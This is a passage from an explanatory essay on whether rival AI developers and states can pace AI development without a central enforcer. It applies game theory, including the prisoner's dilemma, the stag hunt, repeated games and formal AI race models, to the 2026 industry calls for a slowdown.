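# Can AI developers and states restrain themselves without a central enforcer? Shared vision, credible plans and cooperation in races

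## The problem of restraint among rivals

Competition gives each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) a reason to move faster than it would choose to alone. Companies compete for customers and scarce researchers, and governments compete for economic and military strength. A developer that spends extra months on testing is delayed immediately, while much of the benefit, a lower chance of a serious accident, goes to everyone. Some people therefore propose that rivals pace themselves, which means limiting how fast AI systems gain capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Pacing does not have to mean stopping, but it requires each rival to hold back while unsure whether the others will.

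In the summer of 2026 people inside the industry began to complain openly that competition kept them from slowing down. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Amodei went further and said the industry should slow down. President Donald Trump answered a day later that "whoever wins AI wins", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The Speaker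 of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. So company leaders say both that AI is moving too fast and that they cannot slow down alone, while the US government says only that it cannot slow down alone.

### Three conditions

Many people who want AI developed more carefully hold that rivals must share a vision of the good, have a realistic plan, and keep to it without defection, even though there is no hegemonic enforcer. A shared vision of the good means enough agreement on which futures are desirable or acceptable for rivals to want the same plan to succeed. Defection means breaking or refusing a cooperative arrangement to gain an advantage over those who keep to it. A hegemonic enforcer is one actor strong enough to make all the others keep an agreement,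 such as a dominant state or a world government.

No central enforcer exists above the United States and China, and many people would not want one. The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes two ways the transition to advanced AI could fail, "unilateral domination" and "competitive erosion". An enforcer strong enough to stop the erosion would probably also be strong enough to dominate.

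Any one of the conditions can fail while the other two hold. Three invented cases show how.

Suppose two companies have a workable testing plan and full access to each other's data centres, so that neither can cheat. One hopes to hand most of the economy to AI systems once they pass the tests. The other sees that as the disaster it signed up to prevent, and keeps finding reasons to fail the systems. After a year, the first company openly withdraws. The plan fails without any cheating because the companies lacked a shared vision and one of them never wanted the plan to work.

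Suppose two governments share a vision of a good future and trust each other's word completely, but have no plan. They halt the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, for twelve months without deciding what research to do in that time or what result would let the halt end. When the year is over, the safety problem is unchanged and both governments resume training.

Two other governments share a goal and have a good plan to hold off on training runs above a certain size until a joint laboratory has solved a problem they both named. Neither can see into the other's military data centres. Each thinks the other is probably sincere. One starts a small secret run as insurance, its rival's spies hear of it, and within months both are running larger ones.

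### Three games

Game theory applies most directly to that last case. It reduces a situation to the players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than the better coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one, and an equilibrium need not be everyone's favourite outcome.

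The payoffs in the tables below come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), with the original moves renamed "paces" and "races". Each cell lists A's payoff first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
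| **A paces** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A races** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B paces, A gets 1.5 by racing and 1 by pacing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and loses 0.5 by pacing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had paced. AI competition would look like this if the first to reach a decisive capability ended up far better off than the runner-up. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a parallel from arms control in which a defence minister is considering a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons. The minister's best result is to accelerate while the rival keeps the limit, and the worst is to keep the limit while the rival accelerates.

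The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect otherwise.

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

In this table, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. No one gains by racing while their partner paces, so only doubt about the partner leads anyone to race. AI would fit this table if rushing carried such a high risk of loss of control that even a side certain of winning would prefer not to rush. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

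In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A races** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The worst result comes when neither side gives way. Each would rather yield than have both race, but would much rather see the other yield, so in the stable outcomes, one side races and the other holds back. A government that expected a two-sided AI race to end in disaster might give way to a rival that plainly would not stop, which would give the rival a reason to appear unwilling to stop.

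A formula that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote down for AI companies brings out how far apart these games are. Let p be the probability that one company gives to the other's cooperating. Cooperation is rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is the payoff from mutual cooperation, b from cooperating alone, c from defecting alone and d from mutual defection. Put in the numbers from the tables. In the prisoner's dilemma the left side always falls 0.5 short of the right, so no amount of trust is enough. In the stag hunt, pacing wins once p passes about 0.55. In Chicken, pacing wins only while p is below 0.5: the surer A is that B will hold back, the more A gains by racing.

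Askell and colleagues derive from the inequality five things that favour cooperation outside games like Chicken: high trust (p), a large shared gain (a), low exposure for whoever cooperates alone (b), a small advantage from exploiting a cooperator (c) and a bad outcome when everyone defects (d).

### Which game is it?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, since the side that slows alone does worst in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still want to race if it knew that all the others had slowed, so an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs. In a stag hunt, it would no longer want to race, so good evidence about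 what the others are doing might be nearly enough.

Much of the argument about racing, or developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, is therefore about payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute its payoffs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) In their starting table, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 when both race and 0 for restraint alone. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that winning may not bring lasting domination, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1.

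Racing is then no longer better in every case, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. But racing and restraint do equally well against a rival that holds back, and racing still does better against one that races. With these payoffs, any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. That may well be right, but the table cannot establish it, because it is a claim about how governments react to one another. Roussel and colleagues let the payoffs vary and get four strategic "worlds", including one in which both states race and one that is a stag hunt. The most important factor in their model is how bad each state believes a loss of control would be.

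People who think slowing down is a mistake dispute the dilemma's payoffs. AI that acts as its makers intend could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and slowing down would delay these benefits. Safety researchers may also need to study and work with the most capable systems, in which case slower development would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out both arguments but reject the conclusion that slowing down is a mistake. Anyone who finds the arguments strong enough will rank "both race" above "both pace", and under that ranking there is no dilemma.

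Cobben and colleagues offer some evidence of how open the question is. They had an AI model, GPT-5.1, match the 1,612 entries in a public catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. It found real strategic interaction in 604 of them and matched each of those to three games on average. They had instructed the model to be inclusive, which must inflate that figure. Yet when two people read 30 finished scenarios, each written to fit a single game, they agreed on the game in 26. People can mostly tell the games apart once someone has fixed the payoffs, but for advanced AI the parties disagree about the payoffs.

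### Commitment and verification

A commitment is a promise backed by a device that holds its maker to it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, such as a penalty for breaking the promise, from "hard" ones that remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading commander burns his boats. If A commits unconditionally to pace, the prisoner's dilemma remains, because B gets 1.5 by racing and only 1 by pacing. A conditional commitment applies only if named others do the same. If A commits to pace when B paces and race when B races, B gets 1 by pacing and 0 by racing, so B does better to pace.

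Some US states have made a conditional commitment through the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each promises its presidential electors to the winner of the nationwide vote, but the promise takes effect only once enough other states have joined. Commitment can also be used aggressively. In the game of Chicken, a driver who credibly commits to going straight forces the other to swerve.

A condition is of little use if the parties cannot observe whether it holds. Verification means checking that the others are keeping an agreement, and in AI this is difficult even in principle. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation comes in degrees and that a company may spend too little on safety without meaning to. Unless the terms are clear, there may be no sharp line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

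An agreement is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer, if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given what the others will do. Mutual pacing is already self-enforcing in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it needs something more, such as repeated dealings in which a party that cheats can expect retaliation.

### Companies and states

AI companies compete with each other, as do states, but only companies in the same country have a government above them that can enforce restraint. Drug makers also profit from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive. They consider a company to be cooperating on safety if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development,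 even while it continues competing for customers and technical leadership.

Government can also discourage cooperation between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny in the United States may deter AI companies from joint safety testing and from sharing information. Antitrust law limits such cooperation because companies in a price war would also like to cooperate, which would hurt their customers.

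Some critics doubt that the companies are as helpless as they say. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one of them, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." A company that followed this advice in a prisoner's dilemma would have to accept the −0.5, but the advice is better in a stag hunt, at least for a company whose example the others would follow.

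No government stands above states, and a common purpose is harder to assume among them. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see American calls for a slowdown and American rejections of one as part of the same effort to contain China. Restraint among states and restraint among companies also affect each other. The economist Christian Catalini, another of the critics in The Next Web's article, saw no reason for China to hold back just because American companies did. A government that shares his worry has a reason not to enforce restraint among its own companies, and Johnson said that AI companies can regulate themselves. Companies can also relocate, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete for them by offering looser rules.

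### Cooperative AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party believes that defecting serves it better. In a December 2020 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a wider field called cooperative AI. They defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The conduct of AI developers is only one instance of this, and the paper opens with the examples of self-driving cars and pandemic preparation.

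The proposal grew out of older research on systems of many interacting programs, and out of dissatisfaction with the field's focus on pure conflict. Its famous successes were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. But in the great majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each, the players share some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations, and found that studies of pure conflict made up around 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

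They sorted the capabilities that cooperation needs under four headings, and the games show what each is for:

- **Understanding** covers other parties' beliefs, incentives and abilities. Without it, two parties who want the same outcome can still miss it.
- **Communication** can rescue a stag hunt, since a hunter who announces "stag" has every reason to mean it. In Chicken, each driver may pretend not to hear.
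- **Commitment** addresses the prisoner's dilemma, where the players already understand each other perfectly well.
- **Institutions**, from informal norms to legal systems, can change the game by altering its payoffs or linking it to other games.

The field takes the parties' basic aims as given, so it has less to offer on the condition of a shared vision. Alignment research tries to match a machine's goals to its user's intentions, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem. They study the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between parties whose preferences all count. They also warn that greater skill at cooperating can harm others. It can help a group exclude outsiders or collude against them, and the means of making promises credible are similar to those of making threats credible.

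More recent work includes tests of how AI models themselves choose in such games, as in Cobben and colleagues' collection, and tools to help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* describes a 2025 retreat on such tools, where participants discussed how AI could support public deliberation and help mediate between people with different views. They wanted to start with low-stakes uses, including pilots in local government, and move to higher-stakes ones as the tools gained legitimacy.

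## Theories of cooperation without a central power

### The case for an enforcer

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make breaking a promise worse for people than keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B above, a fine of more than 0.5 on racing would make both sides pace. Hobbes did not ask for a sovereign over states. He thought that subjects could still work and live even though their kings were always armed against each other. That argument is less reassuring once states can destroy each other.

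The economist Charles Kindleberger applied a gentler version of the idea to the world economy. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the depth and length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a leader, since Britain was no longer able to keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was unwilling to. Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the international economy stays open when one state dominates it. According to the theory, the dominant state gains so much from a stable system that it will maintain it even if others free-ride, meaning that they benefit without contributing. The theory grew out of two cases, British dominance in the decades before 1900 and American dominance around 1950, which is not much evidence for such a general claim.

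Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the hegemon leads for the common benefit, from a "coercive" one. He argued that both must assume that the other states cannot act collectively. If they can, the hegemon's decline may leave states better off as a group and distribute the benefits better. Where a few mid-sized powers must sustain an arrangement together, each may see that the arrangement will collapse without its own contribution.

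In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) made an extreme version of the case for an enforcer. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could stop arms races and keep a state with a decisive technological lead from harming everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. But his definition is broad enough to include a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another and can tell who breaks it, and many people would call that cooperation without an enforcer.

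Bostrom also set out the main objection to a singleton. When a single state is badly governed, rivals overtake it, people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would have no outside states to compete with it, take in its people or supply better ideas, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent. Trying to create a singleton by force could itself be disastrous, and a race to become the enforcer seems a poor way of choosing one.

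Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three things that could stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody wanted. The first is a world government. The second is a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors, as remote islanders could before farming peoples had ships that could reach them. The third is strong coordination among many independent actors, and most of the theory of cooperation without a central power is about how that could work.

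### The threat of retaliation

Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can punish defection themselves. *Discounted Repeated Games*, from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets T = 5 for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. In the repeated version, the same two players play this game over and over with no fixed end.

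The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. The factor is low if players are impatient or if the game may well end before the next round.

Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. A player that keeps cooperating receives

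R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

So two players can sustain cooperation without a central enforcer if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. The condition does not include S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other cheats, so how badly the victim suffers does not affect whether a player gains by cheating. It may, however, affect whether anyone risks cooperating in the first place.

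This calculation assumes that the other player sees the defection at once and responds in the next round. If there is a detection lag, so that the response takes k rounds, the defector collects T for k rounds before the punishment begins. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If the response to cheating comes after three rounds (k = 3), the discount factor δ must be at least 0.79. A larger prize for cheating also raises the threshold. With T = 50, the ratio is 47/49, so δ must be at least about 0.96 even when the response comes after a single round.

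| Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Response after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| **T = 10** | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| **T = 50** | 0.96 | 0.986 | 0.997 |

If players discount the future only because the game might end, these figures imply that cooperation at the top left can survive a 50 percent chance of the game ending after each round, but cooperation at the bottom right can survive only about a 0.3 percent chance.

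Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same rule for states that act in continuous time. He pointed out that if states could detect and answer a defection instantly, they would gain nothing by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem. His version also shows why fair terms matter. Suppose an agreement gives one side 4 a round and the other side 2, where each had 3 before. The disadvantaged side then needs a discount factor of (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so a lopsided agreement can fail between rivals who would have kept an even one.

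A known final round is a more serious problem. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, noted that people still often cooperate in long finite games. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance the other is "irrational" enough to reciprocate, which makes a reputation for reciprocating worth having.

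### What the folk theorem permits

The grim-trigger result is one case of the folk theorem. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others cannot push it below. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum. This always holds with two players, but with more it requires a further technical condition. The punishments are more elaborate than grim trigger's, because players who fail to carry them out must themselves be punished.

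In the worked example the floor is 1, so full cooperation qualifies, but so do much worse arrangements. Suppose B always cooperates while A defects in three of every five rounds. A then averages 4.2 a round and B averages 1.2. B accepts this if it expects that defecting even once would lead to permanent mutual defection, worth 1 a round. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

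The theorem therefore shows that cooperation without an enforcer is possible, but gives no reason to expect it. Barrett (1998) complained in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the one-shot game cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, while the repeated game cannot explain why they ever fail to. The theorem also doesn't cover effects on people outside the game, such as the customers of a price-fixing cartel.

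### Tit-for-tat, mistakes and extortion

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, to find out which strategies do well in practice. Each program played every other in matches of two hundred rounds, according to ClassBuild's *The Shadow of Tomorrow*. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a larger second tournament, and tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

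Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won overall because it did well with a wide range of partners while other programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod advised players to avoid being the first to defect, retaliate promptly, forgive, and be easy to understand. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he extended the lesson to cases without a central authority, such as the informal truces between enemy units in the trenches of the First World War.

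The tournaments gave players perfect information about each other's moves, and tit-for-tat does badly without it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates and the first retaliates in turn, which Axelrod called an "unending echo of alternating defections". Further mistakes can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Even with a small error rate, the pair spends equal time in all four possible outcomes over the long run, so each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

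Later researchers found several ways to keep the threat of punishment while stopping one misread event from starting a cycle of retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished, up to about one in three with these payoffs. A player using contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for their own mistakes without striking back. If a strategy is too forgiving, however, a rival can disguise deliberate cheating as accidents. This matters for AI developers because an unexplained burst of computing could be a secret training run or something innocent.

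In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a different problem. One player can force a fixed relation between the two scores, for instance by making its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff three times its opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. With the payoffs used here, the extortioner then defects in about 36 percent of rounds and averages 3.73, while the victim averages 1.91. The victim can deny the extortioner this gain only by giving up its own.

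Further work suggested that extortion is less successful in large populations. Two extortioners who meet each get only 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and generous strategies tend to spread at their expense. But this offers limited reassurance to two rivals who deal only with each other. An actor that can endure mutual defection better than its rival may be able to demand most of the benefit of cooperation.

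### Institutions and hard bargaining

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, asked why institutions for cooperation exist if conflict is the rule in world politics. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he expected that many institutions built under American dominance could outlast it, because states find them useful. Regular meetings and shared rules make it easier to negotiate deals and to see who is complying. They also tie each deal to later ones, so a state that cheats on one suffers in later ones. Keohane added that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. This helps less with a new technology, which has few existing institutions to build on.

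In the formula, institutions like these shorten the detection lag and raise the discount factor. Fearon showed that a higher discount factor can also do harm by delaying agreement. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several that both sides would prefer to no deal. In his model, two states disagree over which of two deals to adopt, and each holds out, at some loss to itself, hoping the other will give way. The more they care about the future, the more each values getting the deal it prefers and the longer it is willing to wait.

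In Fearon's example, each state discounts the future by 10 percent a year and, in the least efficient equilibrium, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they are more patient and discount the future by only 5 percent, that chance falls to about 39 percent under his formula, and the average wait doubles from one year to two. The effect is weaker when states can propose compromises, and in some models that allow them, states agree immediately. Still, patience alone may not bring rivals together. Two governments could both want AI development to slow, trust each other to comply, and still spend years arguing over who gives up what.

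Fearon's argument also suggests that the historical record may understate how often fear of cheating prevents cooperation. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so cases in which cheating was the main obstacle may never have led to negotiations. This could help explain why studies of trade and finance negotiations often find little fear of cheating and much arguing over terms.

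### Shared resources and global treaties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that some communities can manage shared fisheries, pastures and water supplies themselves. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such resources unless a state took control or divided them into private property. In one of her cases, which Assadi retells, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey numbered their fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day, which gave everyone a turn at the best ones. A fisher with a good spot that day had a strong reason to watch for intruders, so the system needed no outside police.

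In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like this. Lasting arrangements had clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules that suited local conditions and that users had a say in changing. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Users could settle disputes cheaply, outside authorities respected their right to organise, and large systems had several layers of governance.

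The graduated penalties are nearly the opposite of grim trigger, and they make sense where people make mistakes or have bad years. Some of the other principles would suit AI too. There are few frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, so a group of them could at least define its membership. But monitoring each other would be far harder for developers than spotting a boat in the wrong place is for fishers. Barrett also cautions against extending Ostrom's cases to states, since a government could always have intervened in them. At Alanya, national legislation had given the fishers' cooperative its authority.

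Barrett's own theory concerns global public goods, such as a stable climate, from which no country can exclude another. He began with a flaw in permanent retaliation. After a defection, both sides get 1 a round, though they could each get 3 by cooperating again. They will therefore want to forgive, and a side that expects forgiveness has little to fear from defecting. So Barrett required that the punishers never prefer renegotiating to carrying out the punishment. In his milder scheme, Getting-Even, a country that defects for one round must then cooperate for one round while the others defect.

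Between two countries this works well, because the victim profits from the punishment. In the worked example it gets 5 for that round instead of 3. With many countries, though, the punishers all suspend cooperation with one another in order to punish a single cheat. Let z be the number of countries that cooperate, and let a defector receive bz and a cooperator dz − c. During the punishment only the cheat cooperates, so each punisher receives b. If they forgave the cheat and all N countries cooperated, each would receive dN − c. The threat is credible only if b is at least that large, which means

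N ≤ (b + c) / d

With b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each then gains only 1 per round. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, the limit is two countries. Five countries would each gain 11 from full cooperation, but their agreement could not hold. When the gains from cooperation are large, countries would lose too much by suspending it to punish a defector, so the threat of punishment fails.

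A worked example from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization applies a related model to ten identical countries. Their combined net benefit is 38,000 without a treaty and would be 200,000 with full cooperation. But a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining a treaty of three and 6,200 by staying outside, so the treaty stops at three members. The combined benefit then rises to 57,200, about 12 percent of the possible improvement. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

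Barrett distinguishes breaking a treaty from refusing to join it. Even if every member kept its word on principle, his limit on cooperation would barely change, because countries could still stay out. Good faith among the first signatories is therefore of limited use if another developer can benefit from the lower risk while continuing to race.

His models assume identical countries and cover mainly full cooperation, so they do not rule out partial agreements or side payments to reluctant countries. The limit does not apply to agreements between two parties. That is encouraging if the United States and China are the only states that matter for AI, but less so if a pacing agreement needs a dozen governments or companies.

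### When one defection could end the game

All these theories depend on the victim of cheating being able to retaliate later. An anonymous essay, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that this may not be possible with advanced AI. The reward for overfishing shrinks as fish run out, but an AI lead may grow with use. Rivals also cannot easily see each other's progress. And whoever develops advanced AI first may lock in its position, leaving the others with no equivalent of nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.

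The earlier formula can be adapted to this case. Suppose that defecting for a round carries a probability q of winning outright. The winner then receives W in every later round and no one can retaliate. If the attempt fails, permanent mutual defection follows as before. Cooperation now requires

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P]

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 as before, and W = 50, even perfectly patient players will defect when the chance of winning is above 2/49, or about 4 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, defecting yields an average of 5.9 in each later round, more than the 5 from cheating once. Patience now counts against cooperation, because a permanent victory is worth most to a player who cares about the future. The political scientist Tingley reached a similar result for bargaining between rivals whose relative strength is about to change. The side that expects to weaken has a stronger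 reason to fight now the more it values the future.

Promises do not remove this difficulty. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly, but the favoured country would then be stronger and could demand more. He discusses having each party place a large sum in escrow, to be lost if it cheats, which brings the punishment forward. This could deter ordinary cheating, but it would hardly deter a party that expected to become powerful enough to take the money back.

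Whether the threat of retaliation can deter a secret project depends on how long the project needs to win and how soon rivals would notice it. If it would need two years to reach a decisive capability and rivals would notice after six months, they would have eighteen months to respond, and the threat could deter the project. If they would notice only after two and a half years, the threat would not deter it, however much they care about the future. Verification matters because it warns rivals while they can still respond.

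Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the value of winning apply to W. If W is only 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, sufficiently patient players will cooperate even if they would be certain to win by defecting. But governments and companies act on the prize they believe in, as *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out. Evidence that the prize is illusory would change their behaviour only if each of them accepted it and knew that the others had too.

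## Mathematical models of AI races

A developer in an AI race can gain on its rivals by cutting its own precautions, and the resulting accident may ruin them too. A repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out these features, which account for much of the danger of AI competition. Since 2013 researchers have built models of races that include them. The models predict different outcomes, mostly because their assumptions about the prize and the risk differ.

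### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

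Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory can know what resources it has without knowing how hard AI is to build.) If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. Against that, the team wins one time in n anyway, and now has an extra chance ε of spoiling the victory, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

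s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower precautions. A larger μ raises them, because cutting corners gains little when teams differ greatly in skill.

When every team knows every other's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The runner-up can win only by setting its precautions more than Δ below the leader's. That is worth doing if the leader's precautions exceed Δ/e, so the leader keeps to Δ/e, and a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

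| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowledge generally increases the risk in this model. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing some or all capabilities, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if all capabilities are public. More teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

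The finding that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous is a problem for proposals that rivals monitor each other, but it depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied contests in which a lead only improves the odds. When capabilities are public in these contests, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions. On balance, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They also found that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors had assumed that only the winner's precautions matter.

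Teams in these models choose how careful to be, but a state that is behind (a laggard) can also decide whether to use a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A strong and very hostile laggard may not wait. In a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can be self-enforcing, but when technological supremacy is very valuable, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

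### Four strategic worlds

In all these models somebody presses ahead. Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would instead choose a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Each state chooses once, either to pause or to race. Four quantities decide what it prefers:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
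- the winner's advantage W, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost C of uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable.

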